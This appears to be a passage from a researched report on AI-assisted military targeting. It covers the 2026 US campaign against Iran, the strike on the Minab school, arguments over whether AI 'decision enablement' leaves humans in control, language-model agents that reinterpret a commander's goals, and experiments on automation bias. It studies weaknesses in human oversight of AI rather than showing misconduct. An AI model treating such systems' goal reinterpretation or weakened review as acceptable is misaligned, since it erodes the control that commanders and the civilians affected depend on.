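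More importantly, the 2.9-minute average is based on when weapons were used, and much of the review happens earlier. Albergotti's sources described a list of Iranian targets that the United States had compiled over decades. The average would be the same whether an analyst had spent two days on an Iranian radar station in 2024, a lawyer another hour in January, and a commander ten seconds on its line in a list of 300, or nobody had opened its file since 2019. Advance preparation probably explains the pace of the opening days better than that of the fourth week, when more of the targets must have moved or been repaired by Iran.

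If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each target with a current satellite image and search for the site online, rechecking 2,000 targets would have taken 1,000 hours, or about 31 analysts working eight-hour shifts for four days. A force of more than 50,000 could have supplied those analysts, so at this pace, a final check of every fixed target depended on staffing and priorities.

The Debrief also quotes the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, who wrote that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. That would be about fifty times the rate at which American forces struck targets. If the claim is right, software could propose targets far faster than people could approve them or aircraft could reach them, and whoever drew up the daily list had to discard most of the proposed targets.

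The fast pace of strikes did not win the war. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the systems were meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A commander can personally approve every strike in a campaign even if no one has decided that the campaign needs 13,000 strikes.

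### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls upstairs. On the morning of 28 February, staff heard that war had begun and started phoning parents to collect their children. Many families had half an hour or less to do so.

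The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10.45, roughly an hour after the bombing started, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Survivors and parents said it was closer to 11.20. Most accounts describe two missiles, though some mention three. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that part of the building.

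Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April the local prosecutor revised the official toll to 156, including 26 teachers and seven parents. A technician at the clinic next door also died. Early reports of 168 or 175 dead still circulate.

Reuters found that the attack hit at least six other buildings in the military compound. The pattern in satellite images suggested a precision strike on the whole complex, with the school as one of the aiming points, according to Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). President Trump blamed Iran, although munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran is known to have.

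So the missile probably flew to the coordinates someone had given it. A Tomahawk has no crew to call off the attack, so in practice the last chance to notice the children was before launch.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the two, the watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. According to Just Security, the school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink. It was also listed in a local business directory and had a website with photographs of its pupils.

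The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the American military's information on foreign forces, still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people who briefed The New York Times (2026) on the military's preliminary inquiry.

One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but nobody corrected the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on typed updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors criticised the programme in 2020.

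Old information, which officials have mostly blamed, does not fully explain the error. One report said the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and Reuters could make out the coloured walls in satellite pictures from 2018. If the reported age is right, the image already contained good evidence that the site was no longer part of a naval base, and somebody either failed to look at it closely or trusted the label more than the image.

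Wes Bryant, a former special operations airman who called in thousands of strikes and later advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that planners often relied on outdated imagery, but he still called the attack a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

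In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to the sources, ignoring the warnings directly contributed to the strike. If the sources are right, the officers lacked a fact held in another database and also went ahead despite a warning that their information might be out of date.

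### Who approved it, and what investigators found

The Pentagon has not publicly named the officer who approved the strike. The building was a deliberate target, so it should have gone through the full planning process. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and would have removed it as a target if they had recognised a school. The sources were describing common practice and could not confirm what happened in this case. Specialists can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, an optional procedure called target vetting. One former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has established whether Central Command asked for it.

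An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, according to a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 6 March unnamed officials were telling Reuters that American forces were probably responsible, and on 11 March the *New York Times* reported that the preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation led by someone from outside his command. Its findings reached Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination.

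Cooper faced questions about the strike in the House of Representatives on 19 May. He said his staff had looked into 39 reported incidents of civilian harm and "only one of them correlated with a US strike", the one at Minab. He said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base and would not say that the United States was responsible. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary the same month, asking how analysts can report a doubt about a target and why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst reported one. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published the letter, which set a deadline of 14 August.

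The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. By then a United Nations mission had counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### What part AI played

Critics blamed AI within days. When reporters asked about it, the defence secretary's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list, and he argued that AI would have been less likely to make their mistake, since even an internet search would have found the school.

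The dates support him on the original error. The DIA's entry was already wrong when the analyst noticed the change in 2019, a year before the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven. No headquarters was using the system yet, so it cannot have caused the mistake.

Maven could still have passed the mistake on. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, which makes the March verdict look too simple. But "recommended" could mean several things. Maven may have taken an existing entry from the database and ranked it highly because it was labelled as part of a naval base. It may have matched the coordinates with an available Tomahawk. Or its image-recognition software may have classified the building as military, which would be a much more serious failure of the AI itself. No public evidence so far supports that last possibility over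 the other two.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given how the process works, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. His statement also leaves open what that person saw. An officer who approved a dot labelled "naval facility" had the final say over the strike without knowing that it would hit a school.

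AI might also have prevented the deaths. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. Some targeting experts now want every target automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, which would have helped in Minab if someone had acted on the result.

The size of the opening attack seems a better explanation than the speed of the campaign. The missiles struck within about the first two hours, so planners must have chosen this target before the war, when they were not limited to three minutes per decision. But preparing more than 1,000 targets for a single day meant re-verifying many old entries, and "expediency" may have meant that commanders did not want to lose some of them. If Maven made such a long opening list possible, it contributed to the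 pressure even if it made no error about this building.

It matters a great deal where the ignored alerts appeared. If they were on the screen of the officer who approved the strike, that officer had a good reason to stop and overrode the alerts. If they stayed in a separate program used by analysts, and the commander saw only a finished target, then the person with the authority to stop the strike never learned of any doubt.

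## The argument that enabling a decision is not making it

Even if the commander never saw the alerts about old intelligence, American officials could still say that a person decided to strike the school in Minab. On their account, software may propose a target, rank it and find a missile for it, but an officer with engagement authority makes the decision. The software's part is decision enablement, which means supplying the information, options and speed needed for a decision without making it. David Deptula draws much the same line between supporting the kill chain and controlling it.

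Armed forces can automate nearly all of the search and planning and still keep human authority intact if enabling a decision is different from making it. If there is no real difference, officers could approve every strike in a war while software determined most of what they hit.

### The case for the distinction

Supporters point out that the software produces only information. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide the software's outputs into descriptions, forecasts and recommendations. A false output does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher attacks the bus unless something stops it. Global Security Review argues that no system decides independently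 and that a system's recommendations must still meet "rigid criteria".

The commander can also reject a target that Maven nominates, ask for newer imagery or wait a day. Maven's recommendation is not an order, so a gunner who fired at a building because Maven had ranked it third would have no authority for the attack.

The commander sets the aims and answers for the result. The software searches for launchers because she has decided that they matter more this week than bridges, and she has also decided how much risk to civilians she will accept. If the strike goes wrong, she is the one investigators will question. *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (Goodrich, 2026) quotes a speaker at an army symposium in Honolulu in May 2026 as saying, "Artificial intelligence is not designed to replace the commander."

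Finally, commanders have never seen all the available information. Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he was short of analysts. What reached him therefore depended partly on which files someone had time to open. Software has helped with this filtering for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. If choosing what a general sees amounts to deciding for him, then staff officers have always made decisions for generals. Critics therefore have to show that software differs from a staff in some way that matters.

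All of this can be true of an armed force in general but not of a particular strike. Whether an officer really decided depends on whether she could have decided otherwise, whether she had grounds of her own, who chose the options and thresholds, and what would have happened if she had done nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose software searches for missile launchers in a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It nominates as targets 90 per cent of the launchers and only 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles. That makes 189 nominations, of which 90 are launchers and 99 are not. More than half of the nominations are wrong, despite the low error rates, because other vehicles so heavily outnumber launchers.

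An officer reviews each nomination, approving 95 per cent of the true ones and rejecting 60 per cent of the false ones. On average she approves about 125 attacks, and 32 per cent of them are on the wrong vehicle. If she rejects 90 per cent of the false ones instead, she approves about 95 attacks, and 10 per cent of them are on the wrong vehicle.

These figures give supporters of the distinction solid evidence. An autonomous weapon with the same software would have attacked all 99 of the wrong vehicles, while even the weaker review would have prevented 59 of those attacks.

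But the officer never sees the ten launchers that the software missed. Admiral Cooper promised that humans would make the final decisions on "what not to shoot" as well as what to shoot. Here the software alone passed over 9,811 vehicles. Nobody would want an officer to examine them all, and nearly all were harmless, but any of the ten launchers could fire that night at a base full of soldiers.

### The power to refuse

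An officer may have the authority to reject a nomination but no practical chance to do so. If she has ten hours to review 189 nominations, she can spend about three minutes on each. That may be enough time to assess a truck on an empty road, but far too little if the truck is parked beside a clinic.

Operators of air-defence systems may have only seconds to decide, and Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that nobody can critically assess a target in that time. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, published Australian doctrine has not yet set the standard a commander must meet when AI has written the recommendation and the whole process takes under 90 seconds. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in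 Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them.

Armed forces also have a motive to keep shortening the time for review. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* concludes from recent research that time is the "most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. A headquarters that judges its software by minutes saved will tend to treat a reviewer's hesitation as wasted time, even when only that hesitation prevents a strike on a bus.

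Supporters can reply that an officer in doubt can simply refuse, which takes no time. That works for the truck beside the clinic but not for an incoming missile, where refusing may get soldiers on her own side killed. The reply also assumes that her superiors treat approvals and refusals alike. If she must justify each refusal to a colonel but can approve with one click, she will learn that approving causes her less trouble.

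Time is not enough by itself, either. Planners chose the Minab target before the war, when nobody had to decide in seconds.

### Independent grounds

The officer in the example improves the list because she rejects false nominations far more often than true ones. She must therefore have information that the software lacks, or interpret the same evidence better.

Suppose instead that she sees only a cropped image and the software's label. She can't tell good nominations from bad, so out of caution she rejects 60 per cent of them. She approves attacks on about 36 launchers and 40 other vehicles. There are fewer attacks, but 52 per cent of them are wrong, the same share as before she looked. Even if a headquarters truthfully announced that its officers reject most of the software's nominations, this would be no evidence that they can recognise a mistake.

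She would have grounds of her own if she could watch live video, call a patrol that had passed the vehicle, or open the original image and check its date. A second display that draws on the same database does not help, because it shows the same wrong label, which then looks like confirmation.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, compares the approving officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that the suspect owns the right type of gun and that someone resembling him was near the scene, but leaves out video showing that he was elsewhere at the time. She charges him. An innocent man faces trial mainly because the police officer left out the video, and the prosecutor's signature on the papers explains little.

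The comparison is good, but it makes the prosecutor more passive than she has to be, since she could have asked whether the suspect had an alibi. An officer reviewing a target nomination can likewise ask what evidence counts against it, if the system keeps that evidence and someone has time to find it. Whether the officer can get an answer is a fair practical measure of how much of the decision she is making.

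Wood and colleagues warn that the way evidence is framed can also predispose people to accept a recommendation, even when the whole decision formally rests with them. If the screen shows "launcher, 91 per cent" before the video, the officer starts by looking for a launcher. She would have a better chance of disagreeing if she had to record her own identification before seeing the label.

### Options and thresholds

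Somebody chose the settings that produced 189 nominations. Suppose that person, worried about missing launchers, loosens them so that the software catches 97 per cent of launchers but also flags 3 per cent of other vehicles. It then nominates 394 vehicles, which leaves the officer a minute and a half for each. Even if the haste doesn't make her less accurate, she approves three times as many wrong vehicles. Tighter settings, which catch 80 per cent of launchers and flag 0.2 per cent of other vehicles, give her more time for each nomination and reduce the number of wrong vehicles she approves, but let more launchers escape.

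The same settings can also become more dangerous as a campaign succeeds. If earlier strikes have left only 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the original software produces about as many false alarms as before and far fewer true ones.

| Situation | Vehicles nominated | Attacks approved | Launchers among them | Wrong vehicles among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 189 | 189 | 90 | 99 (52%) |
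| Officer rejects 60% of false nominations | 189 | 125 | 86 | 40 (32%) |
| Officer rejects 90% of false nominations | 189 | 95 | 86 | 10 (10%) |
| Looser settings, officer rejects 60% | 394 | 211 | 92 | 119 (56%) |
| Tighter settings, officer rejects 60% | 100 | 84 | 76 | 8 (9%) |
| Original settings, 10 launchers left, officer rejects 60% | 109 | 49 | 9 | 40 (82%) |

(These are averages, rounded to whole vehicles, so some rows do not add up exactly.)

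An ordinary reviewer using the tighter settings has a slightly lower error rate than an excellent reviewer using the original ones. So the person who adjusted the settings may have affected the number of civilian deaths as much as the officer who approved the attacks. The person who adjusted them might be a major on the commander's staff, or an engineer at a software company who knows nothing about the region. In the last row, four out of five attacks are wrong, even though nobody has changed anything and the officer works as well as ever.

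A commander sets the aims in a meaningful sense only if she chose this balance between missed launchers and wrongly attacked trucks, or at least knew about it. Telling the software to find launchers does not set that balance. The law of war also places duties of care on all those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, not only on the officer who makes the final decision.

The menu of options raises a similar problem. A screen can offer three ways of hitting a launcher but omit the option of waiting until the road clears. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that such design choices may cause harm without any technical fault or human error, because decision-support systems are supposed to simplify the picture of the battlefield.

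### When the person does nothing

Suppose the officer reviews 100 of the 189 nominations and is then called away. If nothing can fire without her approval, the other 89 vehicles are safe for now. If the system attacks unless she objects within a set time, it attacks all 89, about 47 of which are not launchers.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, the operator of a Patriot battery must approve each engagement in manual mode but not in "auto-fire" mode. An operator who freezes may let a missile through in manual mode, or let the battery shoot down a friendly aircraft in auto-fire mode.

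The distinction between enabling and deciding is clearest when nobody fires without a person's approval, because the software cannot then turn its recommendation into an attack, however persuasive it is. But armed forces can lose this protection through ordinary paperwork. If a commander approves a list of 300 targets with one signature and may strike out any line, she in effect has only a veto over each target, and the attack on any target she overlooks will go ahead.

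### Choices made before approval

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, think the approval step gets too much attention. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in May 2026, they call the standard promise of human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time the system requests approval, they argue, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person few real choices.

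For example, software moves the only armed drone in the area to a valley where it predicts launchers will appear. An hour later, a launcher appears in a different valley, next to a village. The drone's small missile would have spared the houses, but the drone is now out of range, and the officer has only a large bomb. She can use it and probably kill villagers, or let the launcher go. She still makes a real decision, but the software had already removed her least harmful way to strike when it moved the drone.

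One reply is that supply officers and planners have always limited commanders' choices in this way, since a general could attack only with the units nearby. That reply works when a person approved the drone's move and thought about what it would leave uncovered, but it works less well if the software makes hundreds of such moves a day and nobody reviews them.

Annett and Giordano would build the commander's intentions into the software beforehand rather than have people approve each of those moves, because waiting for approval would take away the speed that makes the software useful. Their model treats an AI system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(ƒ), which runs from things that should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, to quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum to give S(ƒ), the system's actual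 behaviour. For instance, a commander might give a ban on strikes near hospitals so much weight that no new sensor report could override it, while leaving the software free to reroute drones.

The proposal is a design idea with no reported trial. Its mathematics doesn't help with the difficult part, which is turning an order such as "avoid unnecessary harm" into weights. A commander who signs off on weights she does not understand is in no better position than one who approves coordinates she cannot check. The proposal also gives up much of the distinction that official assurances depend on. If a commander's control comes mainly from rules that the software applies for her, the software is carrying out her decisions as well as informing them.

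### Agency shared between people and machines

Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that anyone can neatly separate the machine's contribution from the person's. She argues that people and AI systems come to share agency, the capacity to make choices and act, when they work together. She also argues that using a machine to compensate for a human weakness creates new weaknesses, such as the well-known difficulty people have in staying alert while supervising a machine. She is responding to an assumption common among military planners, that people and machines can divide the work so that each does what it is best at.

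An officer searching for launchers might share the choice of target with software. She asks the software for likely vehicles near a road, rejects two of the first five, and narrows the search. The software reorders the rest in response. After ten minutes, they have produced a list that neither would have produced alone, and it would be hard to say whether she or the software chose the vehicle at the top.

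Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Time pressure, too much data and the habit of trusting computers all push towards the machine's end. She writes that putting a person only at the last step gives just the "nominal appearance" of meaningful control. That person may also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise reject the common view that these systems augment human decisions without influencing them.

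Defenders of the distinction can accept that AI influences a decision and still deny that the AI takes part in making it. A paper map influences where a general attacks, but nobody thinks the map shares in the decision. Software influences him far more, but that alone does not make it a decision-maker. Bode herself supports part of this reply when she notes that AI systems carry the value judgments of the people who designed them and labelled their data. On that reading, an officer who uses AI shares her decision mostly with engineers and data labellers. Humans still make the decision, but she does not make it alone, which is awkward for officials who name her as the person who made it.

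Bode suggests that armed forces map where their systems fall on the spectrum. They might accept more machine influence over data processing than over target nomination. Wood and colleagues also worry most about nomination, because it lets people offload the choice of who might die. But they add that an intelligence-processing system can make the same mistake, and that it can be just as severe. For example, the entry that labelled a school as part of a naval base was data before someone turned it into a target.

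### Software that runs the search itself

The claim that software only does what staffs have always done is hardest to defend for agents built on language models. Such an agent can plan a task, query databases, direct sensors, check the results and try again until it marks the task complete. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that armed forces cannot use these agents to combine battlefield data for lethal strikes and still meet the standard of human judgment that states have been discussing.

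She explains why commanders would want such agents. Suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which. Programmers of older systems had to anticipate such a goal. An agent could work out that it should look for the hostage's clothes, and notice a patch of matching blue in the images from three cameras.

Davidovic traces the problem to four features that make the agents useful:

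- **Initiative.** The agent decides whether to task another sensor or consult a person. Even if programmers write a rule about when to consult someone, the language model may have to interpret it.
- **Interpretation.** If radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera says 38, the agent may conclude that both have seen the same vehicle. If it is wrong, a second vehicle disappears from the map.
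- **Pursuit of goals.** Told to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent divides the order into smaller tasks and reorders them as events change. It thereby reinterprets what the commander wanted.
- **Memory.** The agent may treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. An operator who does not know this cannot tell whether the agent has made a mistake or knows more than she does.

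Her minimum requirement is only that human judgment form part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. She thinks the selection and combination of data usually explain this better than the final approval does, so if AI agents select and combine the data, the approval cannot meet even that requirement.

She considers three main replies. The first is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, but she answers that their intentions are too far from the outcome once the agent has rewritten its goals several times. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works, but she doubts anyone could follow so many steps without a second AI system that does its own interpreting. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

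Her argument has a gap, though. A commander who relies on human analysts did not select the data either, and may know no more about the target than one who relies on an agent. The agent removes the *staff's* judgment. That loss is serious, because an analyst can raise a doubt that nobody asked about, and twenty analysts will usually make different mistakes, while one program can repeat the same mistake at every headquarters that uses it. But staffs fail too, as they did when the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab never reached the commanders.

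Armed forces could address this gap without giving up agents. They could use ordinary code to set when an agent must consult a person, keep a record of everything the agent discards, and have analysts recheck a sample. Davidovic recommends guardrails that no language model interprets, and new tests that cover people and machines working together. She thinks a ban would be unrealistic, and she mainly warns that a signature at the end, which she calls "window dressing", could distract from these measures.

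She wrote in April 2026 that it was unclear how far such uses had progressed. Lattice, a command system made by Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors, does similar work, but she found no public evidence that a language model runs it. American intentions are clearer. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

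### Where the distinction is sound, and where it is one of degree

SIPRI's comparison separates decision support from autonomous weapons for practical reasons. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance, such as to attack radars of a certain type in a certain area. The user has to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful, and that judgment can become outdated while the weapon searches. With decision support, a person decides whether to attack a particular radar, and the danger is that she relies too heavily on what the screen shows.

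The weapon and the decision-support system therefore need different safeguards. People can limit the weapon's target types, operating area and operating time, and keep a way to switch it off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a bad output. A time limit on the search would not help an officer who cannot question a label.

Decision-support systems can affect human decisions at least as much as autonomous weapons do. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase of the targeting cycle, while decision-support systems can influence every phase, including the choice of targets weeks earlier. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the effect of decision-support systems on the human role is in a sense more complex and wide-ranging. Wood and colleagues add that people may be less tempted to offload a decision when they use autonomous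 weapons. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon knows that she is letting it choose the target, but one who approves a recommendation can tell herself that the computer chose, even though its makers say that she did.

In other respects the difference is only one of degree. A Patriot battery moves from one category to the other when its crew changes the mode, so Blanchard and Bruun would classify a system by its configuration, its rules of engagement and its users' orders, as well as by its technology. It also matters how the software is connected to weapons. In some experimental programmes, decision-support software can point a weapon at a target automatically, which leaves the person less to do before the weapon fires.

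At the far end of the scale, Blanchard and Bruun describe decision support that is effectively an autonomous weapon because the operator passively approves whatever it recommends. In the worked example, an officer who did this would approve all 189 nominations, and her forces would attack the same 99 wrong vehicles as an autonomous weapon would. Her procedure on paper would be identical to that of the officer who rejected 90 per cent of the false nominations, so the only way to tell the two headquarters apart is to measure how often their reviewers catch mistakes.

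## How well people check what a machine proposes

Armed forces are far more willing to announce how many targets they have struck than how many wrongly proposed targets their reviewers have rejected. Most of the evidence about reviewers therefore comes from psychology experiments, equipment trials and investigations of attacks that went wrong.

People can follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. They can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is right, sometimes even after seeing evidence that the machine does better.

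### Trusting a machine too much or too little

An officer who approves an attack on a fuel tanker because the software has labelled it a launcher makes what psychologists call an error of commission: she acts on wrong advice. If a real launcher then drives down the same road and she does not look because the software has not flagged it, she makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to investigate because there is no approval to examine, and often nobody learns of them until the launcher fires.

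Algorithm aversion can lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning because the software raised two false alarms earlier that day. It gets less attention than automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, link this partly to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. But ignoring a machine can also kill people. Before the Minab strike, officials reportedly ignored software alerts about old intelligence, though apparently more from haste than distrust.

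Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 200 nominations and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is mostly a waste of time, and she may have forgotten what a mistake looks like. AI also now tends to make plausible mistakes, which she will not notice without looking closely.

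More accurate software can lead to more wrong attacks if its reviewer becomes less careful. In an invented example, software gets 10 of every 100 nominations wrong and the reviewer catches eight of them, so two wrong attacks go ahead. Engineers then reduce the errors to eight, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half, so four wrong attacks go ahead, twice as many as before. If the engineers instead get the software down to one error in 200 nominations, even a reviewer who catches nothing lets through only a quarter as many wrong attacks as at the start. The effect is a reason to be suspicious of modest improvements, though not an argument against accurate software. It is also a reason to be suspicious of any official who cites a system's high accuracy and its human reviewer as if the two protections were independent.

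### The West Point experiment

Officers could be more prone to automation bias than civilians, because they work under time pressure, know their own limits and may not understand how AI fails. Or they could be less prone, because they train for decisions in which mistakes kill people. Kahn and colleagues tested which is true, and describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

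In May 2025, researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, to take a survey. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most test rounds, they gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing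 testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. In the remaining rounds, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds in which participants received advice from the AI. In those rounds, a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to tell whether the AI was right.

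| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Scored trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the AI, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The rates in the last row are higher than 3.9 and 9.0 per cent because they leave out the roughly half of trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The cadets' twenty mistakes are 3.9 per cent of all 516 trials, but nearly 8 per cent of the remaining 258 or so. A statistical model that also allowed for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI gave the figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. These higher figures are the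 better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake, though the cadets' true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 12 per cent.

The figure of about 45 per cent needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They write that they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals seem to include every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the paper reports 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592.

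If so, many of the trials counted as rejections were not rejections. When the AI's advice was right, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of roughly 258 trials. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of those first answers were probably already right and the cadets had no reason to change them. The rate at which they actually refused a correction could be far below 45 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

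The same problem makes the automation-bias rates too low. A participant whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the AI's answer when the AI was also wrong, because she had already given that answer. This probably happened more often to the civilians, since their practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing.

### What made the cadets more careful

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians and were warier of it. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

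In the statistical model, being at West Point was associated with following wrong advice less often, but neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it had any measurable relationship with following such advice. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from something other than lessons about AI, such as the kind of person West Point admits or how seriously cadets take a survey sent by the course director. Giving every targeting officer a short course on machine learning might do less than an army hoped to stop them following wrong advice.

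The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The civilians hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in most workplaces it would be sensible. In this experiment, though, the description of testing had no connection with whether the advice was right. An officer in a headquarters could similarly give more weight to a product's advice because the contractor said it had passed extensive trials.

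Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a headquarters. The cadets were students, the pictures were much simpler than a drone's view of a street, and nobody would die from a wrong answer. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became commonplace in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft takes no technical knowledge. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, since participants never had a chance to notice something the AI had failed to mention.

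The experiment's design may also have protected participants from automation bias. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target nomination usually sees the software's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so the experiment did not test how a cadet would behave after a month with software that was nearly always right.

The civilian data came from a much larger study by the same research group. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew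 most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

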